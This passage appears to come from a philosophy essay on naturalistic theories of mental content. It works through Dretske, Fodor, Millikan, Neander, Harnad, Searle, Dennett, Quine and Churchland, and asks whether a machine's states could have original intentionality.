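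Dretske himself suggested that a state gets its content during a period of learning. If a teacher shows an animal only flies until the state stabilizes, anything else that triggers the state later is an error. Fodor replied that a pellet would also have triggered it on the last day of training. We could therefore say that the animal learned to recognize flies or pellets, rather than only flies. Ruling this out by appeal to what the teacher *meant* it to learn would use aboutness to explain aboutness. The suggestion also doesn't apply to frogs, since nobody trains them to see flies.

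R also carries information about everything between the fly and the brain, including the light that reaches the eye and the pattern it makes on the retina. A theory must explain why R is about the fly and not the pattern. Philosophers call this the distality problem. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examine 8 basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, and 240 hybrids of them. They call solving the disjunction and distality problems at once "the hard problem" for such theories.

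If carrying information were enough to make a state about something, a machine would need only internal states that vary reliably with something outside it, as a thermostat's do.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was to look at how the causes of a state depend on one another. A fox at dusk can make us think of a dog, but only because we mistake it for a dog. If dogs didn't make us think of dogs, foxes wouldn't either. If we learned to recognize foxes at dusk, though, dogs would go on making us think of dogs. Fodor made this into a condition. For the frog, R means "fly" if:

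1. It is a law that flies cause R.
2. Anything else that causes R does so only because flies do, and flies don't depend on it in the same way.
3. This dependence holds at the time, and is not merely a fact about how the connection began.

The third condition rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dogs salivate only because food did first, but their salivation isn't about food.

The theory explains errors about foxes well, but errors about frogs less well. Robert Cummins argues in *Covariance II* that the dependence may run both ways when one animal looks like another, as when someone takes a shrew for a mouse. The same argument applies to pellets. If pellets stopped triggering R, it might be because they looked different, or because that look no longer triggered R, in which case flies wouldn't trigger it either. Fodor could answer that a change in pellets is the smaller change.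 But if flies turned white, they would stop triggering R, and dark pellets would still trigger it. So whether pellets trigger R doesn't depend on whether flies do, and R seems to mean "small dark moving thing", in which case responding to a pellet isn't a mistake. R might even mean the pattern on the retina, since flies trigger R only through that pattern.

It is also hard to see why one cause of a brain state should depend on another in this way. An electrode can trigger R whatever flies do. In the case of foxes, the obvious explanation is that the state they trigger means "dog", which is what the theory is meant to explain. Hilary Putnam discusses a similar case in his Gifford Lectures. As he understands Fodor, if cats didn't cause people to say "cat", this would most likely be because the word didn't refer to cats, and then pictures of cats wouldn't cause people to say it either. This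 is plausible, but it explains the dependence by appealing to what the word refers to.

On Fodor's theory, a machine's state would be about flies if flies triggered it and anything else that triggered it did so only because flies did. It wouldn't matter who built the machine, or when.

### What the state is for

The height of a column of mercury depends on both temperature and air pressure, so someone can use it to measure either one. The column is a thermometer if its function is to show temperature. People gave the column its function, but a heart has the proper function, in Millikan's sense, of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so. Something can have a proper function and fail to perform it. A pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if disease makes it unable to.

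In 1986 Dretske hoped to find a natural case of error in some ocean bacteria that can't live in oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment without oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards into oxygen, which kills them. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Dretske admitted that we could describe the function either way.

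Millikan looks at the part of the animal that uses the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current edition of *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains how to work out what R means in three steps. First, we identify what responds to R, which is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. Second, we ask why frogs still have this mechanism, and the answer is that it fed earlier frogs. Third, we ask what had to be present when R occurred for the mechanism to feed them in its usual way, and the answer is food. So R means that there is frog food here now, and the frog is wrong about the pellet.

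The same method works for signals between animals. Beavers slap the water with their tails, and other beavers dive. Diving helped earlier beavers when there was danger, so a splash means danger at that place and time. The signal need not be reliable, as long as it accompanied danger often enough to make diving worthwhile. Millikan also has an answer to the distality problem for frogs, which is that the frog's state is about food rather than light or a pattern on the retina, because only the food nourished earlier frogs.

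Fodor objected that evolution can't favour one description over another when both fit the same events. In a pond where all the flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is, snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would have helped frogs equally, so we can say R is for detecting either. Millikan answers that the frogs survived because what they caught was food, so R is about food. Karen Neander also thinks evolutionary history settles what R is about, but she gives a different answer. A frog's visual system doesn't respond to nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured it for doing so. Selection favoured it for responding to small, dark, moving things, and on her theory that is what R is about. Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported in 1959 that a frog will starve surrounded by food if the food doesn't move, which fits her view.

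For Neander, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no error. But frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, and on her theory these frogs misrepresent what is in front of them. She can also explain why R isn't about the retina. Frogs evolved to respond to patterns of light because this was a way of responding to small dark things, not the other way round.

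Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu clarifies the choice between the two theories. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf about. Pietroski says that if we planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them, and that a kimu might not recognize a snorf standing in front of it. It is much more natural to say that the state is about red, as Neander's theory implies. Millikan accepts the odd result and asks how else a tortoise could think of something as food, when nobody can see that a thing is nutritious.

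Others say that R means "small, dark, moving food", or simply "fly". Artiga writes in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that this problem has been a leading reason for people to think the whole project might fail. Bergman is less worried, because he thinks R may have no single exact content, that this is more like vagueness than like having no meaning, and that we have good reasons to suppose the problem doesn't spread to human beliefs. This seems right about the frog, since nothing it does depends on the difference between a fly and a small dark thing. But a zoologist can see something small and dark and wonder whether it is a fly, so she must have two thoughts where the frog has one state, and a theory of content needs to explain how she got them.

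Experiments might help determine what a state is about in some cases. In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a discussion on the Brains blog, one contributor considers whether someone looking at a penny sees one thing or two joined halves. He suggests that if the visual system has a mechanism for tracking objects, researchers could find out whether it registers one thing or two.

It is also unclear how evolution could explain thoughts about democracy or carburettors. Quarks are a particular problem because they are everywhere, so no animal ever gained anything by responding to them selectively. Millikan answers that new states can get functions from the old mechanisms that produce them. Natural selection favoured the mechanism that camouflages an octopus, so a pattern that matches a seabed no octopus has seen before still has the function of hiding the octopus. Similarly, a mechanism that evolved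 for learning to recognize faces can produce a state whose function is to recognize one new person. Nobody has yet worked out in detail how this would extend to quarks.

A machine would need states that selection, learning or a similar process had preserved because they corresponded to things in the world. Nicholas Shea would also accept functions that come from a designer. But if a state is about flies only because an engineer intended it to detect them, its aboutness depends on her intention, and Searle could call it derived. A state the machine developed through its own successes and failures would be a better candidate for original intentionality.

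### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and the particles happen to form an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to discuss philosophy. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on most theories based on selection his brain has no functions, and none of his states are about anything. Most people find this hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of philosophers sympathetic to naturalism, in which this case was the most important reason for not accepting such theories.

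Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about Swampman are wrong. Someone in 1700 might have thought water could exist without hydrogen, because nobody yet knew what water was. In the same way, they say, we can imagine Swampman having beliefs only because we don't know that a belief must have a certain kind of history. David Papineau says instead that his theory is about what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen, just as someone could say what money is made of here without ruling out other kinds of money.

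The comparison with water is fair only if we already have good reason to think that beliefs depend on history. Chemists had independent evidence about the composition of water, but the evidence for this is mostly that the theory handles error well. Swampman may also have experiences, if these depend only on the present state of his brain. Supporters of phenomenal intentionality would then say that his states have content, as they say of a brain in a vat. Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that experience depends only on the brain's present state.

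Some philosophers drop the requirement of a history. Bence Nanay says, roughly, that a part of an animal has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the animal's fitness, so Swampman's eyes could have functions as soon as he exists. This makes the theory easier to apply to something newly built, but critics think it counts too many things as functions.

### The role a state plays

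Another approach, functional role theory, holds that a state's content depends on what causes it, which other states it leads to and what behaviour results. This works best for logical words. Suppose someone who accepts "A * B" is ready to infer A and to infer B, and is ready to infer "A * B" when she accepts A and B separately. Then "*" means "and", although nothing in the world corresponds to it as flies correspond to "fly". Wallis (2012), in *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, classes this approach with the causal theories because roles consist of causes and effects.

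R has a simple role. Small dark moving things cause it, and it makes the frog's tongue dart out. We could describe this as "prey here, snap", but R plays the same role when the thing is a pellet, so the role alone doesn't make the snap a mistake. If we say that R plays its *proper* role only with prey, we are relying on biological function again. People have more complicated states than frogs do. A woman who takes a pellet for a fly may expect it to have wings, and when she sees none, she can tell from the conflict with her expectation that something is wrong.

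The more serious worry is that roles inside the head don't settle what a thought is about. In 1975 Putnam imagined a planet where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and her double on the other planet would have made all the same inferences about "water". Yet she was talking about H₂O and her double about XYZ. We can extend the role to include the liquids that cause their thoughts, but then we have to say which outside causes count, which is the disjunction problem again. A theory that counts every inference also implies, strangely, that someone who learned that flies taste with their feet would change what she meant by "fly".

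On this theory, a machine would need states that interact with one another, and perhaps with its sensors and limbs, the way our thoughts do. If its internal interactions are all that count, running the right program would be enough to make its states about something. The Chinese room is therefore a more direct threat to this theory than to the others.

### How names reach people nobody has met

Saul Kripke's account of naming helps explain why Ava's belief is about Lionel Jospin, though it doesn't explain what R is about, because frogs don't use names. In his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke suggested that a name begins with a kind of baptism and then passes from speaker to speaker. Jospin's parents named him, other people picked up the name from them, and it eventually reached Ava, perhaps through a newspaper. Her belief is about him because of this chain,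 and would be about him even if most of what she had read about him was false.

In his best-known example, Kripke imagined that Kurt Gödel had stolen the proof that arithmetic is incomplete from an unknown man named Schmidt. Someone who believed only that Gödel proved this theorem would still refer to Gödel when she used his name, so she would be wrong if she said that Gödel proved it. If the name referred to whoever fitted her description, she would be talking about Schmidt and would be right. Putnam gave a similar account of words for kinds of thing. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could.

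This is a good account of how reference spreads, but it doesn't meet Fodor's demand. Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker she got it from did. A man who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark doesn't meet this requirement. The required intention is itself about something, and so is the decision at a baptism to name this baby. Kripke said he was taking such intentions for granted.

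To use a name in this way, a machine would have to receive it through such a chain and intend to use it as others did.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) is about how symbols can get their meaning from something other than more symbols. Harnad gives the example of learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words, so that each definition leads to more symbols the learner can't read. Someone who already knew another language might still manage it, as a codebreaker does. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a *first* language, and even the whole of Chinese literature would not help. He thinks a computer with nothing but symbols is in the same position as the first-language learner.

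Some people had answered that the symbols need only be connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad thinks this hides most of the work. To connect "horse" to horses, a system has to be able to recognize horses in different positions and tell them from donkeys. He proposes three kinds of representation:

- Iconic representations are copies of the shapes that things project onto the senses. By comparing them we can judge how alike two horses look.
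- Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever we might confuse with them. We learn most of these from experience, and Harnad suggests that a neural network could do the learning.
- Symbolic representations combine the names of such categories. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded, we can define "zebra" as "horse & stripes", and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognize one.

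On this account, R is at most something like a categorical representation. It picks out small dark moving things, but Harnad says that such a representation doesn't yet mean anything, any more than the image in a camera does. Names start to have meaning only when the system can combine them into descriptions, which the frog can't do. Learning makes error possible. A child who calls a donkey a horse can find out that she is wrong and adjust the features she relies on, but a frog that never has to tell pellets from flies has no reason to separate them.

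Harnad's zebra example shows how a few grounded words could support many others. But features that separate horses from everything a child has met won't separate them from a perfect mechanical horse, so the disjunction problem remains. We also can't recognize Jospin by combining "man" with "Socialist". Still, Harnad has replaced a vague requirement with an ability that engineers can test.

Harnad (1990) argued in *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors*, a reply to the computer scientist Michael Dyer, that grounding takes more than matching dictionary words to objects, because an outside interpreter could set up the match and the meaning would still come from the interpreter. A machine would need to deal with real things as well as we do, as his Total Turing Test requires. He expected most of this work to be non-symbolic, so attaching a camera to a computer would probably not be enough.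 He thought grounding was necessary for thinking, as being in the air is necessary for flying, but couldn't guarantee that it was sufficient.

### Egg foo yung

Searle gave a general reply to accounts like these in 1980, when he answered Fodor and others who wanted to put the computer in a robot. He argued that causes alone don't give a symbol its meaning. Whatever causal connection the Chinese symbol for egg foo yung has with egg foo yung, the man in the room still can't interpret the symbol, because he doesn't know the connection exists. If we tell him about it, he may learn what the symbol means, but then we are relying on his awareness of the connection, and that awareness is itself about something.

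Searle had made a related concession to Dennett, who imagined that the robot was Searle's own body. Searle agreed that if the program told the man to pass the salt whenever someone held up a certain sign, the man would soon guess what the sign meant and would be starting to learn Chinese. He thought this helped his case, since the man attaches a meaning to the sign only when he works out the connection himself.

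This seems to beg the question against Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. They say that the right kind of connection gives a state its content, and none of them requires the animal to know about that connection. A frog knows nothing about its optic nerve, and most people can think about egg foo yung without knowing how their brain cells came to respond to it. If a state could be about something only when its owner was aware of the connection, she would need a second state about that connection, a third about what connects the second to its object, and so on. Searle stops the regress by appealing to the brain's causal powers, which he couldn't explain.

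The example is also a poor test of the theories, because the symbol is a piece of paper in the man's hand. A French newspaper has many causal connections with French politics, but these don't help a reader who knows no French. The theories are about a thinker's own states, not the objects the thinker looks at. In the robot, any such states would belong to the whole system.

Searle has a point about understanding, though. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that theories based on function are not usually theories of how we grasp meanings or are conscious of them. R may be about food even though the frog understands very little. So even if one of these theories is correct and a robot satisfies it, we would know only that the robot's states were about egg foo yung, not whether it understood Chinese.

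### Content from information

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that none of these theories has explained even the kind of aboutness that beliefs have. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) they argue that information, in the only sense that scientists can safely take for granted, is just one thing varying with another. A tree's rings vary with its age, but they are neither true nor false. Content requires conditions under which something is true or accurate. They call the task of explaining content in terms of this kind of information the "hard problem of content", and claim that nobody has solved it.

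Hutto and Myin are right that information by itself isn't content. Tree rings can mislead us, but they can't be wrong, which is another form of the disjunction problem. Hutto and Myin accept that evolution has made frogs respond to flies, and that a frog's response is in some sense directed at them, but deny that this gives the frog a state that represents that there is a fly. If evolution favoured catching flies, it equally favoured catching members of the order Diptera, because they are the same insects. A person can believe that something is a fly without believing that it belongs to the order Diptera, but evolutionary history doesn't seem to give the frog's state any such distinction.

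Millikan can reply that her theory doesn't need this feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories of this type as accounts of what a state refers to, not of how the state presents it. Such an account can leave out the difference between "fly" and "Diptera" and still specify when R is correct. R is correct if there is food and incorrect if there is only a pellet.

It isn't obvious that being incorrect in this sense amounts to being false. A heart that stops pumping has failed, but it hasn't represented anything falsely. Millikan can reply that the heart fails because something is wrong with it, whereas a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet fails because of how things are outside it. That is at least a simple version of what happens when a belief is false, though the frog, unlike a person, can't notice or correct the mistake.

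Hutto and Myin think that content arose only with human social practices, so a frog's states have none. On their view, to have content, a machine would need to take part in practices in which speakers make claims and others hold them to those claims.

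## Whether meaning and thought need original intentionality

Most of the theories just described try to explain an aboutness that a state has without borrowing it from anyone. Some philosophers think there is no such thing to explain. The usual argument that there must be is a regress:

1. A word is about something only because it borrows its aboutness from the thoughts of people who use it.
2. Whatever borrows its aboutness borrows it from something that is already about something.
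3. The borrowing can't go back for ever or run in a circle.
4. So something has aboutness that it didn't borrow.

A chain of loans works the same way. A woman may pay her rent with money she borrowed from her brother, who borrowed it from a friend, but somebody in the chain had money without borrowing it.

*The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of course notes on Searle's theory, explains how he thinks speakers give their words intentionality. A speaker who says "It is raining", and means it, intends to produce those sounds. She also intends the sounds to have their own condition of satisfaction, namely that it is raining. Speaks reports widespread, though far from universal, agreement that language gets its meaning from mental states in some way. Accounts based on what speakers want to convey have trouble with words used silently in thought, when there is nobody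 to convey anything to.

Derived meaning can still be real meaning. Murphy (2014) quotes Searle's later remark that there is "nothing metaphorical or as-if" about saying that sentences mean certain things. Searle contrasted the French sentence for "I am very thirsty", which really has a meaning, with a lawn that we call thirsty because nobody has watered it. The lawn has only "as-if" intentionality, which on his view is not a kind of intentionality.

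One can resist the regress argument by questioning whether the borrowing has to run in one direction. Donald Davidson held that neither thought nor language can be fully explained in terms of the other. It is hard to see how anyone could think about next Tuesday without a language that has names for days, or how those names could mean anything to people without thoughts. Thought and language might therefore support each other, like two playing cards that stand only by leaning together. The regress argument works only if aboutness can't arise from this kind of mutual support.

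The conclusion is also weaker than it may look. Speaks defines original intentionality as intentionality that we can't explain in terms of *other intentional phenomena*, so we might still explain it in terms of something non-intentional. Fodor, for example, thinks that thoughts have original intentionality and that we can explain it in terms of causes.

### Predicting what someone will do

Daniel Dennett rejects the conclusion, and his reasons start from a method of prediction he calls the intentional stance. To apply the stance to something, we first treat it as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. Finally, we predict that it will do what would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

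An engineer could predict a chess computer's moves by calculating the current through every chip, which Dennett calls the physical stance. A programmer could read the code and assume that the machine works as designed, which is the design stance. Someone who knows nothing about chips or code can still assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and predict that it will take an undefended queen. This is the intentional stance. It helps little with a thermostat, since anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can already predict what it will do.

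Dennett imagines a contest between a human being and a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone to her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction after an enormous calculation and can't understand how the human did it with so little information. Dennett concludes that the Martian has missed a real pattern in human behaviour. For him, to have beliefs is to behave in a way that the intentional stance reliably and extensively predicts. He has compared mental states to centres of gravity. There are true and false statements about where a chair's centre of gravity is, although nobody could find it as an object inside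 the chair.

In an exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books in June 1982, Searle took this to mean that nobody literally has beliefs and that we are "just adopting a certain 'stance'" towards each other. Searle held that people have beliefs whatever stance anyone takes towards them. He also said that, on Dennett's view, a suitably programmed system of beer cans would have to feel thirsty and could think Proust a better writer than Balzac.

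A related problem is who takes the stance. Treating something as a rational agent involves having beliefs about it. If I have beliefs only because someone else takes the stance towards me, and she has hers only because a third person takes it towards her, the regress starts again. Dennett can answer that nobody actually has to take the stance, because the pattern in Mr Gardner's behaviour would be there even if nobody were listening to the call. This answer seems right, but it means that Mr Gardner's beliefs don't depend on an observer, so Dennett's view differs much less from Searle's than the word "stance" suggests.

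Ned Block raised a different difficulty by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in an hour's conversation. We could predict its replies very well by taking the intentional stance, yet the machine only looks them up. Dennett has answered examples like this by saying that nobody could build the machine. If there were only ten things to say at each of a hundred turns, it would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So anything that can hold such a conversation must work in some other way. This is a good reason to treat conversation as evidence about what is going on inside a machine, but anyone who gives this reason partly concedes Block's point that the inside matters.

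### A vending machine goes to Panama

Dennett's main argument against original intentionality concerns the "two-bitser" (from the slang for a quarter), a device that accepts coins in an American soft-drink machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a state, Q, and accepts the coin. Some metal slugs also put it into Q, and it sometimes rejects a good quarter. We call these mistakes, but only because the people who built and use the device want it to detect quarters. Without those people, there would be no reason to call it a quarter-detector rather than a quarter-or-slug-detector.

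Now suppose someone installs the device, unchanged, in a Panamanian drinks machine. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't distinguish the two coins. The device goes into the same physical state as before, but that state now means that there is a quarter-balboa, and a US quarter counts as a slug.

Dennett asks exactly when the meaning changes. He doesn't think it matters even if nobody has reset the device's counter, which might have stood at 1,435,792 when it left the United States. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi franchise chose the device because it could detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one there is already a correct detection. If the device arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although somebody may soon notice that it is useful and start using it.

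Hardly anyone objects to this account of vending machines. When Dennett first raised the example in a discussion with Fodor, he immediately replied that it was irrelevant, since "John Searle is right about one thing", namely that artefacts like that have only derived intentionality. Dennett's controversial claim is that the same is true of people.

Dennett's human example is Jones, who looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. On another planet there are schmorses, which only a biologist with special equipment could distinguish from horses. If somebody secretly takes Jones there and shows him a schmorse, does he mistakenly believe it is a horse, or correctly believe it is a schmorse? Believers in original intentionality think there must be a fact about what he believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact. He gives a similar case of a tribe that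 has only ever used its word "glug" for the methane in its marshes. If the tribe calls acetylene "glug" too, it is wrong if the word means methane and right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. The tribe has never had a reason to distinguish the two, so Dennett says the word is indeterminate between these two meanings.

To connect machines with people, he imagines that you want to live until 2401. You put your body in a hibernation capsule inside a giant robot that has to protect it for four centuries. Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to find its own energy, avoid danger, learn from errors and negotiate with other people's robots. It may develop projects of its own, including some you would have hated. Someone who thinks that artefacts have only derived intentionality has to say that all the robot's plans are about things only because of your purposes.

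But Richard Dawkins had described animals as "survival machines" that natural selection built to preserve their genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's intentionality is derived because it exists to protect you, then ours is derived because we exist to protect our genes. Genes don't think about anything, and he says there is "no representation at all" in natural selection. Yet he thinks we can say that it selected hearts because they pump blood, not because of the rhythm of their beating. He says that if anything deserves to be called the original source of meaning, it is natural selection.

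Dennett concludes that we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean, just as the two-bitser couldn't tell which country it was in by closely inspecting its own parts. He also concludes that when two accounts of a state's function fit equally well, there is no further fact about what it means. For example, many animals have visual detectors for patterns symmetrical about a vertical axis. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that in nature such patterns mostly come from other animals facing the viewer. So the detector might mean "vertical symmetry", "someone is looking at you" or "predator, rival or mate", and Dennett doesn't think we have to find a single correct answer.

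### What the comparison leaves standing

The comparison is weakest in its use of the word "derived". The franchise-holder has thoughts about quarter-balboas and gives the device its job because of them. Natural selection has no thoughts, as Dennett accepts, so it has no aboutness to pass on. If our thoughts get their aboutness from a process that isn't about anything, they are original by Speaks's definition, and Dennett has explained original intentionality naturalistically instead of eliminating it. In *Defending Non-Derived Content*, Aizawa and Adams (2006) find four claims in a related paper by Dennett: that people lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that the two kinds don't differ, and that there is no original kind. They argue that he establishes none of these for thoughts. The claims also don't fit together well, since people can't have only the derived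 kind if it is no different from the original.

Searle has a quicker objection, which depends on his claim that there are no functions in nature. On that view, talk of what natural selection built us for is no more literal than saying that a lawn is thirsty.

Fodor wants a fact about what Jones's thought means, and he objects that appeals to function can't supply one. He found explanations of error in terms of what a mechanism is supposed to do "thoroughly unsatisfying". He also thought Dennett left the success of the intentional stance unexplained. We can predict when Mr Gardner will get home because he agreed on the telephone to be there. Fodor thought the best explanation of such predictions is that people have inner states with the contents we attribute to them, and that these states cause what they do. Dennett doubts that each belief needs a separate inner state. He thinks very different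 machinery could produce the same pattern, much as two chess programs can defend the same queen without sharing a line of code.

Some of the dispute comes from confusing "original" with "intrinsic" intentionality. Van Moer complains that many philosophers do this, and fail to notice that a thing's intentionality could be partly intrinsic and partly relative to an observer. If "intrinsic" means depending only on what is inside a thing, the trip to Panama does show that the two-bitser's state has no intrinsic meaning. Putnam's example of water and XYZ suggests that some of our thoughts have none either, since two people who are alike inside can be thinking about different liquids. But a thought can depend on its surroundings, such as the liquid in a planet's rivers, without getting its meaning from another mind.

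So Dennett makes a good case that our thoughts may have no precise content in cases like "glug", and that we can be wrong about them. But he doesn't show that they get their aboutness from something else, as a road sign does.

### Quine's two lessons

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine agreed with Chisholm that nobody can define intentional words in physical terms. Brentano's followers inferred from this that physical language leaves out something real, because people do have beliefs. Quine believed that physical language can describe everything there is, so he inferred that talk of beliefs has no place in a serious scientific description of the world. He still thought such talk was indispensable in daily life.

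Both sides assumed that if we can't translate a word into physical terms, what it stands for isn't physical. Fodor and others later rejected this. Water was H₂O long before anybody could have translated the word into chemical terms. If aboutness is like water, we can accept what Quine and Brentano agreed on about language without having to choose between the conclusions they drew from it.

Quine's more original argument was about translation. A linguist is studying a language that no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and a local man says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might apply to undetached rabbit parts or to brief temporal stages of rabbits. Pointing doesn't help, because whenever she points at a rabbit she also points at a part and a stage of one. To ask whether this is the *same* gavagai as that one, she first has to translate the local word for "same",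 and if she translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", the answers fit rabbit parts just as well. Quine concluded that conflicting translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that nothing else makes one of them right.

He later said that "gavagai" illustrates only a narrower point. As a whole sentence, it is fairly safe to translate it as "There's a rabbit". What remains open is which things the *term* refers to. He had a general recipe for producing alternatives. For any object *x*, let *f*(*x*) be everything in the universe except *x*. No two objects have the same *f*(*x*). We can then reinterpret the sentence "Flopsy runs" like this:

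- "Flopsy" now refers to *f*(Flopsy), which is the rest of the universe.
- "Runs" is now true of *f*(*x*) whenever *x* runs.

The reinterpreted sentence is true if *f*(Flopsy) is the whole universe minus something that runs, which is the case exactly when Flopsy runs. If we reinterpret every name and predicate this way, every sentence keeps its truth value, although the words refer to quite different things. Truth alone therefore can't settle what words refer to.

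A causal theorist will say that Flopsy causes people to say "Flopsy" in a way that the rest of the universe doesn't. This answers the recipe reasonably well but helps less with rabbit parts, which are present whenever a rabbit is. Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that how speakers combine words rules out many such translations. Suppose people call a rabbit a "white gavagai" only if it is white more or less all over. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, they should also use the phrase for a brown rabbit with one white foot. We can save the translation by saying that "white", next to "gavagai", means "part of a white rabbit", but then the account refers to whole rabbits again.

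Searle replied in 1987 that he knows he means rabbits, not rabbit parts, when he says "rabbit". A theory based only on behaviour is refuted, he said, if it can't distinguish the two. One could answer Saul Kripke's puzzle about addition the same way. Define "quus" so that *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 has always given answers that fit both plus and quus. What makes it true that she meant plus, so that the right answer to 68 + 57 is 125? If a calculator printed 5, we could ask its designer whether it had broken down. But Kripke found it bizarre to suppose that we lack direct access to the fact that we ourselves mean plus.

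Dennett sees this conviction as the real source of the belief in original intentionality. The conviction is hard to give up, but a person can be certain that she means plus without knowing what meaning plus consists in. Kripke had trouble finding anything in her past behaviour, mental images or dispositions that it could consist in.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that Dennett gains nothing by tying his views to Quine's. Anyone who disagrees with Dennett about the indeterminacy of thoughts will also disagree with Quine, and the two have little else in common. This seems good advice. The tribe have never needed to distinguish methane from other gases, so it is much easier to believe that their word doesn't do so than to believe that English speakers might be talking about undetached rabbit parts when they say "rabbit".

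### Denying that there are beliefs

Paul Churchland went further than Quine in a 1981 paper. He argued that our everyday way of explaining people is a theory, which philosophers call folk psychology. One of its laws is that, other things being equal, people who want something and believe they can get it by a certain action will perform that action. He thought the theory was probably false, because it tells us almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or how we learn, has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and fits badly with what we know about the brain. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, but eventually concluded that it didn't exist. Churchland expected neuroscientists to conclude the same about beliefs. This position is called eliminative materialism, or eliminativism.

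Terence Horgan and James Woodward answered in 1985 that a theory of why people act as they do isn't refuted by its failure to explain sleep. They also denied that the theory was stagnant, since psychologists use beliefs and desires in their own theories and have extended the everyday account, for instance to unconscious beliefs. Phlogiston is also a poor comparison in one respect, because chemists had a better theory of burning when they dropped it, whereas nobody can yet look at Mr Gardner's neurons and predict when he will arrive.

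Churchland thought that brains represent the world through patterns of activity across large numbers of neurons, and that these patterns don't divide up into separate sentence-like beliefs. Alex Rosenberg goes further and denies that anything in the brain is about anything. In *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011) he considers the neurons that store what someone knows about Paris and asks how one clump of matter could be *about* another. A red octagon is about stopping because drivers interpret it that way. If the Paris neurons were about Paris in the same way, some other neurons would have to interpret them. Those neurons would have to be about both Paris and the Paris neurons, so they would need interpreters too. Rosenberg concludes that no neurons are about anything, and that our impression of having thoughts about Paris is an illusion.

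He supports this with research on learning in sea slugs. Training a sea slug to withdraw its gill changes the connections between its neurons. Human memory involves many more neurons but depends on similar changes. Few people would say that the slug's neurons are *about* an electric shock, and he doesn't see how more neurons changing in the same way could produce aboutness.

Rosenberg starts from the same premise as everyone who uses the regress argument, that aboutness can't always come from an interpreter. Searle infers that some aboutness doesn't come from one, whereas Rosenberg infers that there is no aboutness at all. But his conclusion depends on assuming that neurons could be about Paris only in the way that a road sign is about stopping, which Dretske, Fodor and Millikan deny. Someone who thinks that their theories all fail will find his conclusion more tempting. His sea slug example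 is less persuasive, because a whole can have a property that none of its parts has, as Searle's tyre does.

### Does the denial refute itself?

Many people think eliminativism is absurd as soon as anyone states it. Lynne Rudder Baker, who called it a kind of "cognitive suicide", pressed this objection in *Saving Belief* (1987). Roughly, someone who asserts that there are no beliefs is presumably expressing a belief. If the claim is true, they have no belief to express, and it is unclear how they could have asserted anything.

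Churchland answers his critics with a parody. Someone who believes that living things contain a vital spirit hears a sceptic deny it. She replies that the sceptic refutes himself, because if he were right he would have no vital spirit, so he would be dead and his words would be meaningless. Her mistake is to assume that being alive requires a vital spirit. Churchland says his critics similarly assume that asserting something requires a belief, which is part of the theory he rejects.

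The parody works against anyone who treats the objection as a quick proof. But people who rejected vital spirit could show that a sceptic was alive by pointing out that he was breathing. To make the cases parallel, Churchland has to say what asserting something is if it isn't expressing a belief. He can at least begin to do so, since he holds that brains represent things with varying accuracy.

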